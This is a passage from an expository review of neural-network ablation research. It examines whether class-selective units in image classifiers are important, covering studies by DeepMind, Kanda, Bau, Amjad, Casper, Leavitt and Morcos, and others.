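| Zhou and colleagues, Places | Change in accuracy on the worst-hit class | about −0.22 | more damage |

The two groups agreed about overall accuracy but disagreed about the strength of the correlation in the last row. Zhou and colleagues called it particularly strong. In their 2018 review, Barrett and colleagues put it at about −0.22 and called it significant but relatively weak. They added that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many were unimportant.

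DeepMind's researchers have the stronger case here. Squaring the correlation of 0.22 gives about 0.05, so the units' selectivity ranking accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in their damage ranking. That is too little to identify the units that a given class depends on. The index is also a poor measure of selectivity when there are hundreds of classes, which may have weakened the correlation. The L1 norm did better. It was the only attribute tested that correlated with damage to both overall accuracy and the worst-hit class.

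But Zhou and colleagues had other evidence that recordings are informative about a unit's role. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's deletion, given the unit's selectivity score for every class. They trained it on the fifth layers of three copies of the network and tested it on the 512 fifth-layer units of two others. It picked the correct class out of 365 for 38 percent of those units. When they used scores for overlap with human concepts instead, the number of correct predictions differed by no more than three. Selectivity therefore predicts fairly well which class a unit matters most for, although it is a poor predictor of how much the unit matters.

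### Replications in other networks

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) examined a perceptron small enough to describe unit by unit, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. It classified 94.6 percent of MNIST's test digits correctly. Deleting unit 12 in the first hidden layer reduced overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each, while accuracy on four of the others fell by less than 10. Deleting unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and mainly affected the digit 1.

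Meyes and colleagues concluded that unit 19 was easy to interpret but no more important than other units, which agrees with the DeepMind result. Their example also shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Ones make up about 11 percent of the test images, so deleting a unit that served only that digit could lower overall accuracy by at most about 11 points. By overall accuracy, unit 19 looks about a quarter as important as unit 12, although deleting it did nearly as much damage as losing one digit can do. Meyes and colleagues also inferred what each unit represented from the damage caused by deleting it, and didn't measure its selectivity beforehand, so this is not an independent test of whether selectivity predicts importance.

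How far the distribution of a unit's incoming weights had moved from its random starting point did predict the unit's importance in their network. For four of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, the distribution had hardly moved, and deleting any of these units made little difference. The relationship also held across 400 units in 20 further networks. Like the L1 norm, this measure can be calculated from the weights alone, without test images.

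They also removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, and then retrained the network. After they deleted a quarter of the filters in either of the two most sensitive layers, one pass through the training data brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of its original level. All the other experiments described here deleted units without retraining, which shows what a particular trained network depends on but not what a network of that design needs to do the task.

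In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues at Osaka University repeated the DeepMind test on late layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, where selective units are common. They deleted units from two fully connected layers in each network, each with 4,096 units, and measured the rise in loss after each deletion. Besides the selectivity index, they used sparseness, a measure from physiology that is close to 1 if a unit responds to very few images. As before, a negative correlation means that deleting the more selective units did less damage.

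| Layer | Selectivity index and damage | Sparseness and damage |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first fully connected | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19, first fully connected | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19, second fully connected | −0.10 | −0.13 |

The DeepMind group had found no relationship in late layers, and Kanda and colleagues suggested that differences in design or training might explain the discrepancy. Deleting units by setting them to zero may also contribute. A sparse unit is already at or near zero for most images, so deleting it can't change the network's answers much. In the two layers with sizeable correlations, the correlation is larger for sparseness.

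"Unselective" is a relative term in this study. The median index in AlexNet's first fully connected layer was 0.90, and the example of an unselective unit scored 0.71, so it responded about six times as strongly to its preferred category as to the rest. Kanda and colleagues also calculated each category's mean from only the five images in that category that the networks handled best.

The researchers did find selective units whose deletion improved the network, a kind of evidence that had been missing when harm was suggested in 2018. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, deleting any one of 597 units in the more selective half lowered the loss. The effects were tiny, with a reduction of 0.05 percent in the example the researchers described. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss on its preferred category and lowered it on the others. The fall on the others is almost guaranteed,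 because the researchers picked only units whose deletion lowered the total loss. But that selection doesn't explain the rise on the preferred category, which indicates that even units that slightly harmed the network overall were helping with the category that recordings would have linked them to.

Kanda and colleagues tested whether a layer performs better without selective units, as it should if those units only hurt performance. They deleted many units at once and varied the proportions of selective and unselective units among those that remained. Accuracy was highest with a mixture of the two.

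Later studies of overall accuracy mostly agree with the original finding. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, report that deleting highly selective units causes only small deficits, and only in some cases. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, which Morcos co-wrote, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed feature maps from a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, starting with the most selective. In most of the network, this did less damage than removing maps in random order, but it did more damage in the last of the four modules, just before the output. Those layers provide the information about individual classes needed for the final classification, so it makes sense that class-selective units matter more there.

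### Features that many classes share

Class selectivity is a strange thing to look for in a network's early layers. A unit that detects vertical edges helps the network recognise lorries, horses and ships, so it should have a low selectivity index, and deleting it should do a lot of damage. This alone may explain the negative correlation between selectivity and importance in the early layers of DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network.

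In *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018), Jumpei Ukita directly tested the importance of units selective for a feature. He measured how strongly units in image classifiers preferred bars at a particular angle, the property that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Deleting the orientation-selective units in the lower layers substantially reduced accuracy on new images. Morcos and colleagues had been right to warn that their result might not extend to selectivity for features.

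Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found something similar near the other end of a network. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 (a 16-layer relative of VGG-19) trained to recognise the 365 scene classes of Places. For each class, they ranked the units by how much deleting each one harmed recognition of that class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of deletions on validation images, so that units which looked important by luck would not inflate the results.

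The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Bau and colleagues tested how well the network told ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Units deleted | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
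| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Deleting the 20 units most important for ski resorts reduced the network's accuracy on that class to near chance and barely affected the other classes. When only those 20 units remained, the network could still recognise ski resorts but little else. The other classes followed the same pattern. On average, deleting a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

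These 20 units can't be dedicated to ski resorts. Each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, drawn from the same 512 units, so the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Snow and trees occur in many scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a human concept were important to many classes, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This counts directly against the blog post's claim that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones. It doesn't contradict the paper's finding about *class* selectivity, because a good snow detector doesn't have to be selective for any one class.

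In the classifier, the researchers chose units by the damage that deleting them caused, then looked at what those units detected. They reversed the order with a network trained to generate pictures of churches, first finding the 20 units whose activity best matched the positions of trees and then deleting them. The area of trees in the pictures fell by 53 percent. The buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Here selectivity for a concept did predict what a group of units would do, but other units could also produce trees, since some trees remained.

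*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports a similar result for faces. Silencing groups of face-selective units in an image network hurt recognition more for the categories to which those units responded more strongly. The correlation was −0.61, where the minus sign again means a loss of accuracy. This is much stronger than the −0.22 for single units, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the −0.61 comes from silencing whole groups and measuring the damage to each category separately.

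### Which measure answers which question

An engineer who wants a smaller network needs to know how many more mistakes it will make on an ordinary mix of images. Overall accuracy or loss is the right measure for this purpose, and class selectivity is a poor guide. But overall accuracy and loss weight each class by its share of the images, so a unit that only one class in a thousand depends on will always look dispensable.

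Per-class accuracy is the relevant measure for someone worried about a particular kind of failure, such as a network no longer recognising ambulances. The worst-hit class shows whether the network depends on the unit for any class. With enough classes, at least one will nearly always lose a little accuracy, so the comparison with random directions was necessary.

A claim that a unit is "for" cats requires a narrower test, which measures how deleting the unit affects the class or concept that its recordings point to. Kanda and colleagues ran this test on some of their units, and Bau and colleagues ran it on groups of tree units. In both cases, the damage was to the class or concept predicted from the recordings. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues also kept a few units and deleted the rest, which tests whether those units are enough without the others.

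All of these measures can underestimate a unit if other units carry the same information.

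## Deleting many units: memorisation, generalisation and redundancy

Deleting many units together can reveal the importance of information that several units share. Morcos and colleagues did this in the other half of their 2018 study to learn how networks that generalise differ from networks that memorise. They chose the units at random rather than by their selectivity.

### Networks that memorise random labels

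In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image classifier can learn its training images perfectly even when their labels are random. Morcos's group used random labels to train networks that memorise to different degrees. They shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images, keeping the number of images per class the same. Nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label, so a network can only get it right by memorising it. All the networks still reached about 100 percent training accuracy.

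The group expected the memorising networks to be more fragile because of description length, the amount of information needed to specify what a network has learned. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. If all the labels are random, each takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a network that has learned them all must store about 166,000 bits. If the labels are correct, a network can get most of them right from general regularities, such as that ships tend to have water around them, which take far fewer bits to store. A memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity and more of its single directions, so a direction disturbed at random should be more likely to be one the network depends on.

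Morcos and colleagues said that this is a rough intuition. It assumes that memorising takes up a sizeable share of the network. In a large enough network, random deletions would nearly always miss the memorised material, or spare units could hold copies of it.

They tested the idea with cumulative ablation. They put the units in random order, set the first to zero, then the first two, and so on, and recorded accuracy as the deleted fraction grew. They deleted units from every layer of the MNIST network, but only feature maps from the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They repeated this with ten random orders so that the result would not depend on a single unusual one. They measured accuracy on the training images because a network trained on random labels cannot do well on new images. Each curve therefore starts near 100 percent and ends at chance.

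In all three kinds of network, accuracy fell sooner as units were deleted if some of the training labels had been random. The order of the curves did not always match the fraction of random labels, so the method is better at distinguishing memorising networks from others than at measuring how much they have memorised.

Deleting units only tests directions in activation space that line up with individual units, so the group also added random noise to every unit at once, which pushes a layer's activity in a random direction. They scaled the noise to each unit's usual variation and gradually increased it. Among the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, those trained on random labels again lost accuracy at lower noise levels, so their fragility is not limited to the deletion of whole units.

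However, neither experiment confirms the explanation from description length. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so if the correct class scores only slightly higher than another, almost any disturbance can change the output. Networks that have memorised arbitrary labels may classify many images by such small margins, which would make them fragile even if they used no more directions than other networks.

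### Predicting performance on new images

A network trained on random labels can only memorise them. Morcos and colleagues also tested whether fragility goes with poor generalisation when the labels are correct. They trained 200 networks of the same design on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The five that generalised best withstood the deletion of random units better than the five that generalised worst.

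To compare all 200 networks, the group reduced each curve to the area under it, which is the average accuracy over all deleted fractions. Curves with different shapes can have the same area. The area is 0.55 for a network that stays at 100 percent accuracy until half its units are gone and then drops to 10 percent, and also for one whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 to 10 percent. Networks with larger areas tended to generalise better. The networks fell into clusters rather than a smooth trend, perhaps because training had arrived at only a few kinds of solution, but the relationship also held within clusters.

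Computing the area takes only training images, so it might be used to estimate how well a network will do on new images without setting any aside for a test. The group tried this in two ways.

The first was to decide when to stop training. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall when the loss on test images started to diverge from the loss on training images, the usual sign that a network has begun to memorise. During training, area and test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728, so a larger area tended to go with a smaller loss. (The study gives this figure for an MNIST network in its text but for a CIFAR-10 network in the graph's caption.) However, successive measurements of one network are not independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

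The group also used the area to choose between training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size (the number of images per weight update). Area and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area.

| The setting picked by area was | How often | By chance |
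|---|---|---|
| the best of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen setting was about one percentage point less accurate than the best one. That is a good result for a measure that uses no test images, but it was tested only on small images and one network design, and the group said that harder datasets would need further work. The learning rate also varied in both the set of 200 networks and the set of 192, and it could affect robustness and generalisation separately, which would make it a common cause of both.

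### Dropout and batch normalisation

If robust networks generalise better, training networks to be robust might improve generalisation. Dropout, an existing method, seems likely to make them robust. It switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, so the network has to learn to work without them.

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout should protect a network only up to the fraction used in training. A memorising network with spare capacity can become robust to dropout by storing copies of the same information in several units. If it keeps three copies in three units, and training switches off 20 percent of units at random, the probability of losing all three at once is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, which does little harm. If an experimenter later deletes 60 percent of the units, the probability rises to 0.6³, or about 22 percent. Training did not encourage the further copies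 that would have protected the network at this level of deletion.

The experimental results were consistent with this. The group trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, on correct labels and on random ones. Both sets of networks lost little accuracy until the deleted fraction reached the dropout rate used in training. Soon after that point, the networks trained on random labels began to lose accuracy, while those trained on correct labels stayed accurate much longer, and to a similar extent whatever their dropout rate. Dropout made memorising harder, since networks with random labels took longer to train and ended up with worse solutions at higher rates.

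Batch normalisation had a clearer effect on robustness to deletion, although it was not designed for that purpose. The group trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without, and those with it were consistently and substantially more robust. Their feature maps also had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information with the class. The group suggested that batch normalisation discourages a network from concentrating information about a class in a few units, and that this might partly explain why it helps networks generalise.

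The networks without batch normalisation had many dead feature maps, which complicates the comparison. Deleting a dead map does nothing, so these maps should have made the networks look more robust. The real difference in robustness may therefore be larger than the measured one. But a dead map also carries no mutual information, so some of the increase in mutual information with batch normalisation may only be due to fewer dead maps.

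Batch normalisation changes many things about training at once, so the comparison cannot show that lower selectivity made the networks robust. Testing this requires an experiment that changes selectivity directly, which Morcos later helped carry out.

### Later tests of the prediction

Other researchers soon used the area under the curve too. *AL2* (2020), which proposes a training penalty on activations, uses it as one of several checks on generalisation and reports that its results are consistent with the others. In one comparison, however, networks trained with the penalty already had a larger area when they still performed about as well as those trained without it. The difference could be an early warning of later memorising, or it could mean that the penalty affects robustness without affecting generalisation.

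Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the smallest fraction of weights that each could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10 percent. They set individual weights to zero, not whole units, either starting with the smallest or at random. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare this fraction with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and its error on training images. Kendall's correlation measures how often two rankings put a pair of networks in the same order. A value of 0.65 means that they agree on about 82 percent of pairs.

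They also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, which addresses the worry about common causes.

| Setting that differed | Smallest weights first | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| All settings together | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation (altered copies of training images) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
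| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Most of the overall agreement comes from networks with different dropout rates. Dropout reduces memorising and also trains a network to tolerate deletions, so it could produce the correlation by acting on both. None of the measures that Kuhn and colleagues tried did well among networks that differed in data augmentation or weight decay, and their robustness measure did better than the others among networks of different widths. But a measure based on margins, meaning how far the training images are from the point where the network would change its answer, reached 0.81 overall. This fits the idea that fragile networks are those that get the right answer only narrowly. Kuhn and colleagues also tested statistically for a direct causal link, and concluded from robustness's low score that such a link was somewhat less likely for robustness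 than for margins.

So robustness to random deletion does help predict generalisation, but the 0.914 from 2018 is probably a poor guide to how well it does so in general. The later study doesn't contradict that figure, because it did not vary learning rate or batch size, the settings named in the DeepMind sweep.

### The order of deletion

Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, found what looks like the opposite of the DeepMind result. They trained 80 VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, varying the training method and the fraction of random labels. For each class, they ranked the feature maps in the last convolutional layer by how active they were for that class's training images, and deleted the most active first. The networks that generalised better stopped recognising the class after fewer deletions.

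They also deleted the least active maps first and noted the point at which accuracy on the class peaked, which gives the number of maps that serve the class best on their own. They combined the two results into a single score:

score = (deletions needed to lose the class + maps left at the peak) / (2 × all maps in the layer).

A low score means the class depends on few maps. This score and a related one, based on the area between the two curves, together predicted the generalisation gap with a correlation of 0.979 across the 72 networks used to fit the prediction.

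The two findings are compatible. For example, a network that generalises well might use 20 of a layer's 512 maps to recognise a class and keep working until it has lost half of them. Another network that has memorised its training images might use 300 maps for the same class but fail if it loses a tenth of them.

| | Most active maps first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Class uses 20 maps, tolerates losing half | fails after about 10 deletions | fails after about 256 |
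| Class uses 300 maps, tolerates losing a tenth | fails after about 30 | fails after about 51 |

The generalising network looks robust to random deletions because most of them miss the feature maps it depends on. This affects how to interpret the 2018 study's conclusion that networks generalise well when they rely less on single directions. Random deletion measures how much performance drops when an arbitrary set of units is removed, so a network can do well on that test and still depend heavily on a few particular units for each class.

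Part of Zhao and Zhang's result follows from the random labels. If the labels are completely random, the images in a "class" have nothing in common, so no small set of maps could respond to all of them. They also found the same pattern in five ImageNet networks with correct labels, whose test accuracy ranged from 37 to 66 percent. But five networks is a small sample, and they differed in several training methods at once, including dropout.

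### Two units with the same signal

Suppose two units each output 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the "cat" unit in the last layer gives each a weight of 2. For a picture of a cat, the cat score is

2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

If the best competing class scores 1, the network answers "cat". Deleting either unit leaves a cat score of 2, so the answer stays the same. Deleting both leaves 0, and the network gets every cat wrong. An experimenter who deletes one unit at a time sees no drop in accuracy, although the network needs at least one of the two to recognise a cat.

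Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, use two identical neurons to show that recordings can mislead in the other direction. Both neurons have high mutual information with the class, so a ranking based on recordings puts both near the top, although the network could do without one if the other's weights were adjusted. Amjad and colleagues preferred cumulative to single deletion because of such redundancy. They also note that Meyes and colleagues had already found that deleting a pair of units often does more damage than the two single deletions added together.

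The surviving unit does not become more active to compensate, unlike the neurons in Barrett, Denève and Machens's model of neuron loss. The cat score falls from 4 to 2, and the answer stays the same only because 2 is still more than 1, so measuring the loss would reveal part of the damage. In some language models, later layers do change their output to make up for a deleted part, which is called self-repair. With either redundancy or compensation, performance may hold up over many deletions and then collapse, so a single deletion is weak evidence of how close the network is to failing.

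### Prunable and redundant units

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) used constructed examples in *Frivolous Units* to show that redundancy does not always make a network robust. They call a unit prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer. A unit can have one of these properties, both or neither.

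The two cat units would be redundant but not prunable if their weights were 6 and −4. The cat score for a cat would then be 6 − 4 = 2. Deleting the unit with weight 6 would change the score to −4, and deleting the other would change it to 6. The units carry the same information, but the network depends on both because their contributions have to balance. A unit is prunable but not redundant if its activity is unlike that of any other unit and its outgoing weights are zero.

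Casper and colleagues wanted to know why making a network wider, with more units in each layer, usually doesn't harm its accuracy even though it gives the network more room to memorise. They trained networks from a quarter to four times the usual width. To measure prunability, they deleted random units and counted how many they could remove before the network changed its answer on 20 percent of test images. To measure redundancy, they calculated how many independent patterns of activity were needed to account for 95 percent of a layer's variation. In nearly every case, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both.

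When they trained networks on random labels, the number of frivolous units still grew with width, so having many such units doesn't mean that a network has generalised. One of the few exceptions fits what the DeepMind result would suggest, since in a 56-layer ResNet trained on random labels, the number of prunable units did not consistently grow faster than the network.

The group also compared two sets of AlexNets that differed only in width and in how widely their random starting weights were spread. In one set, the wider networks were much more resistant to random deletion than the narrow ones. In the other, the gain was much smaller, and the extra units tended to duplicate one another instead. Accuracy held up as width increased in both sets. Robustness to deletion can therefore vary for reasons that have little to do with performance on new images, which is a good reason not to compare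 it between networks trained in different ways.

### Deleting the least informative units first

Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation to return to the question of whether informative units are important. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They averaged their results over 35 or 50 networks per setting. They ranked the units by mutual information with the class, and also by a selectivity measure of their own. For each class, this second measure compares the unit's responses to that class with its responses to all images, and the unit's score is the largest difference:

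selectivity = the maximum over classes y of Σₜ P(t | y) log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)].

Here t is the unit's response, which they simplified to on or off. A perfect detector for one of ten equally common classes is always on for its class and on for a tenth of all images, so it scores log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, but its mutual information with the class is only 0.47 bits.

When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together and deleted the least informative first, accuracy fell faster than with random deletions, which on its own would suggest that uninformative units matter more. But when they ranked and deleted units within a single layer, deleting the least informative units generally did less damage than random deletion, and deleting the most informative generally did more.

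This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the pooled data. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each. In those trained with dropout, most first-layer units had lower mutual information than any second-layer unit. Deleting the 100 units with the lowest mutual information therefore removed nearly the whole first layer and cut the rest of the network off from the image.

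Amjad and colleagues concluded that their results could be reconciled with DeepMind's in this way. That explains the negative correlation across the whole CIFAR-10 network, but not why the DeepMind group found no relationship within the later layers. Batch normalisation may account for some of that difference, since DeepMind's convolutional networks used it and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results when they added it to theirs. Deleting units cumulatively may account for more, because it also removes the duplicates that hide a unit's contribution. Even without batch normalisation, the relationship did not always hold. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, deleting the *least* selective units did more damage than deleting units at random.

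Their CIFAR-10 networks also showed redundancy in a trained layer. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Deleting those 70 made classification impossible, and keeping only those 70 had almost no effect on accuracy. In the fourth layer, which had 500 units, they had to delete about 250 of the highest-ranking units to make classification impossible, yet 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. The fourth layer therefore had considerably more useful units than it needed, and deleting any one of the 250 would have revealed little.

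### Deleting face units as a group

Neuroscientists usually study damage to whole regions, such as the face-selective areas of the visual cortex, and several groups have carried out the equivalent experiment in networks. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle studied an AlexNet trained without labels to represent each image differently from every other. They identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, using the same pictures that researchers use to locate such areas in brain scans. They then deleted all the units of one kind, in every layer, and measured how well a simple classifier could still sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories using the remaining units.

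ImageNet has no category for faces, but deleting the face units most reduced accuracy on dog breeds and on objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten worst-hit categories fell by 53.2 percentage points, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. Deleting the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used separate images to pick the ten categories and to measure the damage, so the drop doesn't simply reflect chance in one set of images. Across all 1,000 categories, the damage from one kind of deletion was on average unrelated to the damage from another (mean correlation 0.02).

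As a control, they deleted random groups of units, with as many units in each layer as the group of face units. These deletions did not hurt some categories much more than others. The face units' shared selectivity, not just their number, therefore determined which categories their deletion hurt most.

By contrast, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, grouped units by position rather than by response. They studied a network that steers a robot's metal loop along a bent wire, and divided one of its late layers into ten groups. Deleting a group shifted the robot's movements in a consistent direction, whatever the image, but no deletion completely destroyed the network's ability to make a movement.

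Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single VGG-16 to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed separate sets of units for the two tasks. When Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, deleted this network's face units, accuracy on faces fell from 92.54 to 30.45 percent, an even larger drop than the one for dogs and seat belts. But these "face units" were the 20 percent of feature maps in the last convolutional layer whose deletion did most damage to face recognition. Because the researchers selected them by that damage, the drop doesn't show whether units that *respond* to faces are important.

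Lado and Dobs tested this in the same network. They ranked the feature maps by four measures of face selectivity and compared these rankings with the one based on deletion. The fraction-type index matched best, but its correlation was only 0.29 in absolute value. A map's selectivity was a weak guide to its importance, even in a network with a clear division of labour between faces and objects.

The results for groups therefore don't conflict with DeepMind's result for single units. Deleting every face unit also removes the duplicates that could compensate for the loss of any one of them, and measuring the damage category by category reveals losses that look smaller when averaged into overall accuracy. The 2018 study also found only that selective units were no more important overall than unselective ones. A group experiment would contradict this if deleting selective units reduced overall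 accuracy more than deleting the same number of unselective units. The control by Prince and colleagues instead tests whether the damage is concentrated in particular categories. The group experiments do count against the stronger suggestion that a network might not need its selective units at all.

Even that depends on whether the network is retrained. Miao and Dobs retrained the damaged VGG-16 on both tasks while keeping its face units at zero, and its accuracy on faces recovered fully. It also recovered when they kept both the face units and the object units at zero. The retrained network apparently didn't recover by using the object units for faces, because deleting them afterwards harmed object recognition about as much as it had in the original network. Miao and Dobs did not identify which units it used for faces instead, so it may have developed new face units or spread the task over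 many less specialised ones.

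## Changing selectivity during training

Miao and Dobs's retraining experiment showed that a large drop in performance after deleting units doesn't mean the task requires them. Weights in later layers adjust to those units during training, so deleting them does damage even if a network without them could have learned the task equally well. To find out whether a network needs to learn selective units, an experimenter has to train one that has few of them.

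After Ari Morcos left DeepMind for Facebook AI Research, he and Matthew Leavitt, a resident on the company's residency programme, studied how selectivity changes during training.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the loss that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity.

They could do this because the index is differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it. They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that the late layers, which have more units, would not dominate the average. They left out the output layer.

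When α is positive, higher selectivity lowers the loss, so training promotes it. A negative α has the opposite effect. At α = −1, the network's mean selectivity is added to its loss, so reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the total loss as long as the classification error rises by less than 0.13.

They trained 20 networks for each value of α. The designs were an 18-layer ResNet for Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and a 20-layer ResNet and a version of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10.

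| Network | Mean selectivity, no penalty | With penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | up 2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
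| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

The gain in the first row is from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising, because a network whose units had an average index of 0.01 classified almost as well as a normal one. A unit with that index responds only about 2 percent more strongly to its preferred class than to the rest.

Promoting selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy fell at even the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and was about 25 percent at an α of 5. They checked two trivial explanations for the drop. The first was that units were dying. Promoting selectivity did leave many dead units in ResNet20, but accuracy still fell when they changed the activation function so that no unit could die. The second was that units were getting a high index by being silent for nearly every image. But at a setting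 that had already lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 5 percent, most units were still active for over 80 percent of images.

The title, *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, is stronger than these results justify. Reducing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three networks, and the two-point gain there may not be due to selectivity, since a network that overfits its training images can benefit from many kinds of extra constraint. The contrast between the two signs of α is better evidence that selectivity itself matters, because at a strength of only 0.1, ResNet18 improved with the penalty and got worse with the reward. The evidence that most class selectivity is unnecessary is much stronger, because that result held in all three networks.

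### Selectivity that moves elsewhere

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing much selectivity. The simplest way is to raise every activation by a constant, which lowers the index, and have the next layer subtract it. Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also lowered precision, a second measure of selectivity, so this is unlikely to fully explain the drop in the index. Adding a constant can't change precision, because it doesn't change which images activate a unit most.

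Selectivity could also move from single units into combinations of them. Suppose a ten-class network has a unit c that is 1 for cats and 0 otherwise, and a unit d that does the same for dogs. Both have an index of 1. Now replace them with

u₁ = c + d and u₂ = 1 + c − d.

The new units have indices of 0.80 and about 0.38, so the mean drops from 1 to 0.59. But the next layer can still compute c exactly, as (u₁ + u₂ − 1)/2.

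Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which matches combinations of units and therefore ignores this kind of remixing. If the penalty only remixed the units, a penalised network should be as similar to an ordinary network as it is to another penalised one. Penalised networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other, at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18, so the penalty did more than remix the units. This doesn't show that the selectivity had gone, since other changes to training could also make networks less similar.

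For the other control, they looked for the selectivity directly, by searching each layer for a new set of perpendicular axes with the highest possible mean index. The highest mean they could find fell as the penalty got stronger, which is good evidence that selectivity had fallen in combinations of units as well. But it was always higher than the mean for the units themselves, so the penalised networks still had combinations that were more selective than their units.

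In the last two convolutional layers, the best score hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggested that the penalty might have less effect so close to the output. The result in the last layer probably could not have been very different, because each output unit takes a weighted sum of that layer's units, and those sums have to differ between classes for the network to classify anything. The experiment therefore shows that a network can do without selective units near the output, though it may still need selective directions there.

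The search covered only as many directions as there were units, all at right angles to each other, so it could have missed a larger set of overlapping directions. The index also averages each feature map over all positions, so it could miss class information carried by where a map is active.

The effect of the penalty depended on which layers it was applied to. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only the first three layers, accuracy improved in ResNet18 and barely changed in ResNet20. When they penalised it in only the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a percentage point at best, and ResNet20 got worse. This agrees with the deletion experiments, in which selective units mattered most near the output. But promoting selectivity in the last layers lowered accuracy immediately in both networks.

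### The first epochs of training

Ranadive and colleagues investigated why networks learn class selectivity when they can work with so little of it. They trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules. It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

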